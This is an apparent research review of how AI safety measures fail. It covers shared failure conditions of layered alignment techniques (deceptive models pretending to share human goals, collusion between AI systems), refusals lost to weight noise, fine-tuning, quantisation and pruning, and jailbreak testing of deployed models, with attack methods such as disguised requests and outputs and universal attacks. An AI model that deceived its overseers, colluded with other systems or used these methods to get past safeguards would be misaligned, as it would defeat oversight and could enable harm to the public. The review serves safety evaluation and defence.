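- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
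- Training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these conditions would threaten each technique, according to their summary.

| Technique | How it works | Threatened by | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
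| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Models argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |
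| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit into current training methods, but the same five of the seven failure conditions threaten all three. Combining them would therefore add less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. It also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI, which developers may reject because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

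Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared failure condition is also weaker evidence than a measured correlation, because two techniques that could fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail together.

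The argument is strongest when a single condition would defeat every layer. If that condition has a 5% chance of occurring, the risk of joint failure is at least 5%, no matter how many such layers a developer adds. This is why Dung and Mai would often prioritize research on a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other layers.

*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of layers, concedes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break them all at once. But it argues that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced, so the correlation between failures should stay below 1. That is plausible if the AI has one chance and little information. The argument is much less reassuring if the AI can try repeatedly and observe the results, or if its training data describes the defences.

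## Does safety collapse suddenly when the model's weights are changed?

People often alter a model's weights after its safety training. A company might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, or a hobbyist might compress it to fit on a laptop. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can remove the refusals deliberately, so how gradually safety fails matters most to people who want to keep the refusals. They need to know how much they can change the model before it stops refusing harmful requests, and whether they would notice the loss before it was nearly complete.

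### The safety basin

The idea that refusals survive small changes and then collapse comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random noise to the weights of four open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and measured

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

θ is the model's weights, d is a random direction, α is the distance moved in that direction, and S is the ASR. The researchers scaled the noise to the size of each layer's own weights, so at α = 0.1 the noise is a tenth as large as the weights. At every step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, without using an attack. A program counted any response without a stock refusal phrase toward the ASR.

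The attack success rate (ASR) barely changed while the weight change (α) was small, then rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, and it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. By contrast, Llama 2 7B's scores on three multiple-choice tests changed gradually as its weights moved along the same kind of random direction.

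Some choices in the experiment could make the edge look sharper than it is. With 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart, so a decline that happened entirely between two of them would look vertical even if it was smooth. The 80 requests are also blunt and similar. On the full set of 520, the four unaltered models failed to refuse at most 2.5%. When models are far from complying with any of the requests, it can take a lot of noise in the weights before they comply with even one, and they may start complying with the others at similar noise levels. With borderline requests, the failure rate would probably rise gradually within the basin.

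The keyword judge counts gibberish as a success for the attacker. At α = ±0.5, Llama 2 answered both a harmful request and a simple sum with strings of unrelated words. Gibberish can't explain the whole rise, because the model wrote fluently up to about 0.4. At −0.25 it solved the sum and began writing a tutorial about computer viruses, while at +0.25 it still refused. The basin also kept its shape when Llama Guard 2 replaced the keyword judge.

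To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] for α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out points where S(α) = 100

The score is an average over three random directions. Llama 2 7B scored 85.3. Vicuna scored 73.3 in one comparison and 77.4 in another, so a gap of a few points means little. The system prompt can matter far more. Removing it from an older version of Mistral 7B cut the score from 74 to 21.

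VISAGE can't show whether a basin has a steep edge. Its formula leaves out the points where safety is completely gone, so a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond scores 100, and so does one that makes the same switch at α = 0.1. A model whose ASR rises in a straight line from 0% at the centre to 100% at both ends scores 50, the same as one with an ASR of 50% everywhere. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest that others measure width separately.

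### Do other abilities collapse too?

The contrast between sudden loss of safety and gradual loss of capability may come from how capability was scored. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) marked each generated answer as right or wrong, and found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding as well as safety. They attribute the gradual decline in the earlier work to a score based on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. That probability can change considerably before the model's answer does.

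Some of their basins slope. As the noise added to each weight of Qwen2.5 7B grew from 0 to 0.004, its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74, then dropped to zero by 0.006. These units differ from Peng and colleagues' α. The performance of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, declined smoothly, and larger models had clearer and wider basins.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic language ability, so noise that stops these models from refusing also makes them useless to an attacker. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model had a much narrower safety basin, so noise could stop it from refusing while it still worked.

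### Random noise and training

A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions. If refusals depended on 1,000 of those, a random change would have, on average, only one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Training on harmful answers is different because it moves the weights in a direction that makes those answers more likely and refusals less likely.

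Chen and colleagues compared several directions at the same scale. Along the worst direction they could find, every ability disappeared at the smallest distance they tested. The directions that fine-tuning took on Qwen2.5 7B fell in between:

- Qwen's own further training, which produced a long-context version of the model, behaved much like random noise.
- Training on general instructions gave narrower basins with sharper edges.
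- A few steps of training on harmful examples led to a rapid collapse of refusals, while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

A wide basin under random noise is therefore weak evidence that refusals will survive fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose a model stays safe on a share p of requests, on average, when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, the fine-tuned model with the same noise is safe on at least

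Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

of requests, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5 7B they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed share is then 61% at D = 0.003 and 24% at D = 0.006. But one training step that changed each of 7 billion weights by just 0.00001 would move the model a total distance of about 0.8, where the guarantee is practically zero. The bound has to hold even for the worst direction, so it promises very little about ordinary training.

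A wider basin would extend the guarantee in proportion. Chen and colleagues widened a model's basin by adding noise to the weights during pretraining, and the model lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning. It had 127 million parameters and no safety training, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals.

### Why harmless examples can break refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often damages its safety considerably more than adding random noise to its weights, even though nothing in the data discourages refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the curved path that training takes.

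1. They measure a safety skill by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of skill is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher information matrix F records how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in each direction.
2. A small number of sensitive directions account for nearly all of that reaction.
3. A random change of length η costs η² × trace(F) / 2n on average, where n is the number of weights. With billions of weights, the cost is negligible.
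4. Training follows the gradient g of the new task, and the gradient changes along the way. After training time t, the weights have moved by −tg + (t²/2)Hg plus smaller terms, where H is the curvature of the new task's loss. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, Hg may point into them.
5. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as t². The loss of skill grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴.

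Under a t⁴ law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Whenever a test stops, 59% of the loss so far has come in the last fifth of the training time. This is enough to make the curve look like a cliff, but no point on it marks a sudden change, and a shorter test would show the same shape. Springer and colleagues conclude that the seemingly sudden failure follows a smooth curve.

That doesn't follow for refusals. The law describes log-probabilities, which Chen and colleagues show can change smoothly while right-or-wrong scores drop suddenly. The law also applies only early in training, and only if the curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues assume this push rather than measure it, because the calculation takes too much computation for large models. Their claim that the loss is inevitable depends on that assumption.

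Springer and colleagues' experiments tested other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on a hundred random maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to about 3.5. Llama's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 when the researchers trained all its weights, and didn't rise when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Two of Llama's LoRA results show no increase, although the researchers write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

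They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. When all weights were trained, this overlap was larger for datasets of bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary harmless ones. But it didn't clearly single out the most important case for the theory to explain, a set of 100 harmless examples chosen because they damage safety. Those examples raised Llama's score to 3.70. The overlap didn't predict harmfulness under LoRA either.

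### A threshold or a steady rise?

Experiments that fine-tune models on only a few examples seem to favour a threshold. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10 harmful examples, its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. The rate was 90.2% with 50 examples and 95.4% with 100. Nearly all the loss had occurred by 10 examples, the smallest number they tested, so we can't tell from these results whether it was sudden. Springer and colleagues cite other work in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, or held for several steps and then failed quickly.

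They also cite an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. This shows how much the choice of weights matters, but it doesn't show whether safety collapses once the amount of change passes a threshold.

Safety declines less abruptly when harmful examples are mixed into ordinary training data. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples and varied the share that were harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to new malicious requests, with ordinary fine-tuning and with their defence.

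| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

About a third of the rise under ordinary fine-tuning came with the first 5% of harmful data, and half came with the last 5%. Small differences in the rate are probably noise, because when Yang and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% and varied the total from 500 to 2,500 examples, the rate moved between 12.4% and 17.6% with no trend, even though the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 250. The jump to 46.8% is much larger than that variation, so the harm may accelerate as the harmful share grows, but more shares would have to be tested to tell.

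Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, also found that harm rose with the share of harmful data on Llama 2 7B, and with the number of training steps on purely harmful data. Accuracy on the user's intended task hardly changed. A company that tested its fine-tuned model only on that task would miss the loss of safety, whether it was gradual or sudden.

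The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Ten harmful examples on their own did far more damage in Peng and colleagues' test than 50 mixed with 950 harmless ones did in Yang and colleagues' test, although the two teams also trained in different ways. When Peng and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 demonstrations of safe answers, Llama 2's ASR stayed at 0.2%. The effect of harmless examples varies widely too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 of them raised the ASR to over 70% or only 13%, depending on which ones the researchers picked.

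Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same with larger sets in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in three ways.

| Training examples | VISAGE | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Those calling for moderate changes to the model | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Those calling for the largest changes | 48.8 | 18.4% |

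The intermediate rates in both tables suggest that the model stops refusing different requests after different amounts of training, or that it refuses some requests only part of the time. VISAGE may also give some warning, since with the mildest examples it had already fallen by a sixth while the model still refused about 94% of harmful requests.

Defences can use these differences. Bach and colleagues leave out the examples that would change the model most. In AsFT, Yang and colleagues take the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training, and penalise any change at right angles to that direction. They reason that harmful training moves the weights at right angles to it, where they find the basin narrow. But a model has so many weights that random directions are nearly at right angles to it too, and the basin is wide in those directions. So a right angle alone can't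 make a direction dangerous, even though the penalty worked well.

### A sudden change during preference training

The results of safety training can change abruptly as developers adjust its settings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and a number called β sets the balance between following those preferences and staying close to the original model. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tried 13 values of β on three 7-billion-parameter models. Mistral's score on a few logic questions was positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01. Qwen 1.5 changed smoothly, and Llama 2's logic score stayed negative.

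The evidence for a sharp transition is weak. The logic score is based on three questions. Its positive values ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, while repeated runs at a nearby setting had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure, but in the usual derivation of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. None of the questions tested refusals.

A second result could matter more for safety if it also holds for safety behavior. Mistral models trained at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 ended with worse logic scores than models trained only at 0.01, so returning to the milder setting didn't undo the damage. The models trained at both settings also had twice as much training, which could account for some of the difference.

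### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but adds rounding error. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every method it tested reduced safety, and that fewer bits did more damage. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found less consistent effects in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

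- The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.
- The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B was more likely to continue a harmful answer that Kaya had started for it. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judge model, and human labels put the increase higher.
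- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random error of the same size. Individual random errors moved the rates by up to several points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding error up and down, behaviour changed almost in a straight line. Half the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, and the full error lowered it by 10.3. Compliance did not stay flat at small error sizes, probably because Llama was already complying with nearly half the prompts, and many were close enough to the boundary between complying and refusing for a small change to switch the response.

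Safety can change much more sharply when engineers leave the weights unchanged but round the numbers in a model's key-value cache, its working memory of earlier tokens, to fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and counted how many of each model's refusals turned into compliance. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one. Qwen2.5 7B began to collapse at 6 bits. Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, declined gradually before it collapsed at 2 bits.

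Going from three bits to two makes the rounding more than twice as coarse, because three bits divide a range of values into seven intervals and two bits divide it into three. Gemma's refusals could have declined quite smoothly between those two levels, but a cache can't use two and a half bits, so an engineer who removes one more bit would see a sudden drop either way.

In some of these collapses, the whole model fails. With a 6-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 1,803 times its normal level. Mistral 7B's result is more worrying because an operator who monitored only perplexity would have seen almost nothing wrong. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost 15.2% of its refusals. The problem also occurs in ordinary serving software, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one standard 8-bit format.

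Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where each model stores the information it needs to refuse. Coarse rounding can erase that information all at once if only a few directions in the activations carry it, but the damage tends to build up gradually if many layers share it.

### Removing parts of the model

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights, neurons or whole layers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing layers from small models cut the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model family. The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead removes parts linked to unsafe answers, and it raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effect therefore depends on what the developer removes, but these before-and-after figures don't show how steeply refusals decline as more is removed.

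*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing a well-chosen 1 to 5% of neurons badly weakened safety but did little harm to general ability. Its method repeatedly prunes the neurons that safety depends on most, then retrains the model to refuse without them, so that refusal depends on more of the network. If Xu and colleagues' explanation also holds for changes to the weights, a model trained this way should lose its refusals more gradually. Testing this would require measuring refusals at many levels of pruning, before and after the retraining.

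## How do deployed frontier models hold up as attackers spend more effort?

People who use Claude or ChatGPT can't change the model's weights, so to get past the safety measures they have to find wording that works, which takes time and skill. The natural measure of stress on these models is therefore the attacker's effort, usually counted in hours of work. Hours are a rough measure, because an expert gets further in an hour than a beginner.

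### Why the first universal attack matters most

A universal attack is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) explains that these attacks are a concern because serious harm usually takes many exchanges with the model. Someone with a universal attack can ask all the questions without finding a new method for each one, and can share the method with others.

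An average attack success rate (ASR) gives little warning of sudden failure. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours and find a universal attack on the last attempt. The ASR for the whole period is almost zero, but from then on it might be 90%. Protections against many behaviours fail at the same level of effort because they share one weakness.

Nobody knows in advance when the break will come. If attackers find universal attacks at an average rate of λ per hour of combined work, then

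P(no universal attack after H hours) = e^(−λH)

The risk of a successful attack therefore grows smoothly with effort, even though the protection fails all at once. If testers find no successful attacks in H hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/H successful attacks per hour.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. Anthropic wrote principles about which content to allow (recipes for mustard, but not for mustard gas), had Claude generate examples of allowed and disallowed content, and trained the filters on them.

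In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but that result is still compatible with a rate of one such method per 1,000 hours. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

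Anthropic then built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of users' ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and computing use rose by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make this version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of them used a universal attack, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

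The lighter version may not have been weaker than the prototype. If attackers find one universal attack per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test will turn up none about 44% of the time. The timing of the four successes is more informative. All four came in the last two days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they were equally likely on any day. Participants were probably building on what they had learned, although Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

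Real attackers would face harder conditions than the participants did. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, so a method that worked once kept working.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests at Anthropic. Attackers had got past the 2025 design by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so the output filter couldn't recognise it. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they then added a cheap check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter.

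In the production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the low-compute check is an activation probe. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

Participants had to find one method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score on that question's checklist was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

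| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

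The ranking is less certain than these rates suggest. Even if the production version were no stronger than the 2025 design, it would have had at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing half the questions, raising the top prize and giving participants sample questions with their checklists.

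The production version's refusal rate of 0.05% is also only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The improvement looks larger in their comparison because they use the 0.38% from the 2025 paper.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production version, and the one person who found a high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work. The total is a better guide to what an ordinary group of attackers would need, because it includes the people who failed. A skilled or lucky attacker can succeed in about 30 hours.

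Who takes part in testing matters as much as how long they spend. No participant in the prize programme found a method that beat the two-stage filter on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme found universal attacks on the filter, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Partial successes

Protection did not always fail in a single step, since many methods worked on some of the questions but not all of them. All 339 participants in the public demo passed the first question, six passed the seventh and four passed the eighth. Of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in the later tests, 16 worked on only six or seven questions.

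Disguising a question can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a poor answer, although the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that lower accuracy less.

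Partial successes can give a developer some warning if somebody is looking for them. They can also make it unclear how serious a break is, as happened with Claude Fable 5. The US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for all users.

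Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it aims to keep attacks either narrow or very expensive, and reports that testers, including AISI, had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal attack. Anthropic has an interest in calling a break narrow. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another case, in which a hacker announced a break soon after launch and the company denied it was a real break.

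Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for such disputes in cybersecurity, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much more the attack lets someone do than existing tools do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. An attack that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, however reliably it works.

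### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has found universal attacks on every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while the newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

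Both attacks worked about equally well once the expert had them. AISI's universal attacks generally draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model of similar capability. The better safety measures therefore took about 40 times as long to break, but left little more protection afterward. It is harder to judge whether protection was already weakening during those seven hours, because AISI gives only the time of the final break.

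Each time comes from one test, and luck affects how quickly an expert finds an attack. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with a constant chance of success per hour, the longer time would be at least 42 times the shorter in about 5% of comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but one seven-hour result is a poor estimate of how long the next expert would take.

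The same model can also take much longer to break in one domain than in another. Davies gives an example that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Across all domains, its protection would fall in steps, with biology failing last. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to break. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safety measures. Some extra monitors, for instance, cover only one category of misuse.

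Seven hours is a large improvement over ten minutes, but still less than one working day for an expert. AISI points out that a beginner would need far longer. Davies also says attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences improved, so the same number of hours may put more pressure on a model now than a year or two ago.

### Thousands of behaviours, a few rounds each

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) did the opposite, testing 7,826 behaviours with very little effort on each. The attackers were uncensored Qwen models of 27 and 32 billion parameters, and the targets were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

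| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that develops the most promising rewordings, up to three rounds | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewording after each refusal, up to 12 rounds (some categories only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Just over half of the successes in the three-round search came in the first round (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). These totals don't match the confirmed successes behind the table, 393 and 685, so the shares are approximate. On these figures, the search broke about 3.2% of behaviours on Fable 5 in the first round and about 1.5% of the remaining ones in each later round. As in long conversations, the behaviours that are easiest to break probably fail first.

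Franco concludes that extra rounds gain the attacker little. That holds for this attacker within three rounds, but three rounds are too few to show whether the models would fail suddenly after more. An attack that took an AISI expert seven hours would have counted as a failure in this test. Franco also describes the models as breakable under sustained automated pressure, but three rounds is hardly sustained pressure, and each attack failed on more than 90% of behaviours. The attacks targeted each behaviour separately, so the study doesn't show whether any successful wording would have worked as a universal attack.

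Fable 5's advantage in the search comes largely from its empty replies. Across the search and the persuasive rewording, it returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Some empty replies may have come from a filter in front of the model. They still protect the public, so the success rates across all attempts better reflect the risk from the system as tested.

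Here too, results vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. With the search and the persuasive rewording combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where the two Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. A newer version can therefore lose protection in one area while gaining it in another.

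The rates depend heavily on the judges. Requiring all five judges to agree would cut the combined rate for these two attacks from 5.8% to 1.4% on Opus 4.8, from 2.7% to 0.8% on Fable 5 and from 8.2% to 4.1% on Fable 5.1. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and reported a rate of about 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8, instead of 8.5%. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that model's worse result.

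A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is reported. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, lists attack success rates of 0.41% on Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8 for instructions hidden in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The summary doesn't specify whether these are the shares of attempts that succeeded or the shares of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. If they are shares of attempts, and each attempt on a given model has the same, independent chance of success, 200 attempts would break 56% of scenarios on Fable 5 and 99% on Opus 4.8.

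### Plain requests and disguised ones

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then rewritten using known attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for five of the eleven categories and overall.

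| Category | Plain requests | Attacked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| All eleven categories | 11.1% | 18.7% |

Failure rates rose most under attack in the categories that looked safest with plain requests. Rates ranged from 2% to 20% with plain requests and from 15% to 23% under attack. A low failure rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist even a modest attack. However, the plain-request rates are based on few responses. With 24 requests per category and eight models, the 1.6% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses.

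The overall gap of 7.6 percentage points is also an average across models with very different results. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that those three larger models may have recognised the disguises or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have misclassified their answers.

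The judge's errors are a serious problem for these results. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of a perfectly safe model's responses, about twice the measured average under attack. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark itself, but that share is unknown, so the true rates could be well below the published ones. If it also wrongly flagged safe responses more often for attacked requests than for plain ones, judge error accounts for part of the gap between them.

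### Attackers who are less capable than their target

Attackers can put more pressure on a model by spending more hours or by being more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They removed the refusals from 22 open models to use them as attackers, and tested 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pairing, they recorded the share of 50 behaviours that the best of four attack methods elicited within 25 attempts.

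They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. The median curve across targets is

ln[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Plotted against the gap, the ASR follows an S shape. It is close to zero when the attacker is far weaker than the target, rises through the middle and levels off near 100%. For an attacker with a score of 62%, about the strongest in the study, the formula gives these rates:

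| Target's score | Capability gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.34 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | −0.61 | 14% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The loss is more gradual than sudden, because it is spread over most of the range of scores. Panfilov and colleagues describe a sharper drop in the best result any attacker achieved against each target. That rate declined gradually as targets approached the strongest attacker's score, then fell quickly once they passed it. The fitted curves are S-shaped partly because a straight line on this scale always becomes an S when converted back to percentages.

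Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training. AISI found an even weaker link between capability and resistance. In a public competition where people attacked AI agents, the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. The two findings may be compatible, because weak automated attackers could struggle against any capable target, while skilled people's success may depend mainly on how much work the developer has put into safety.

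That makes it risky to extend the curve to human attackers, as Panfilov and colleagues do. They assume a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives an ASR of 31% against a model with the same score and about 7% against one that scores 96%. But people also reuse tricks that worked on one behaviour when they attack the next, which is how a universal attack spreads through a domain. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their automated attackers couldn't do this because they tackled each behaviour separately.

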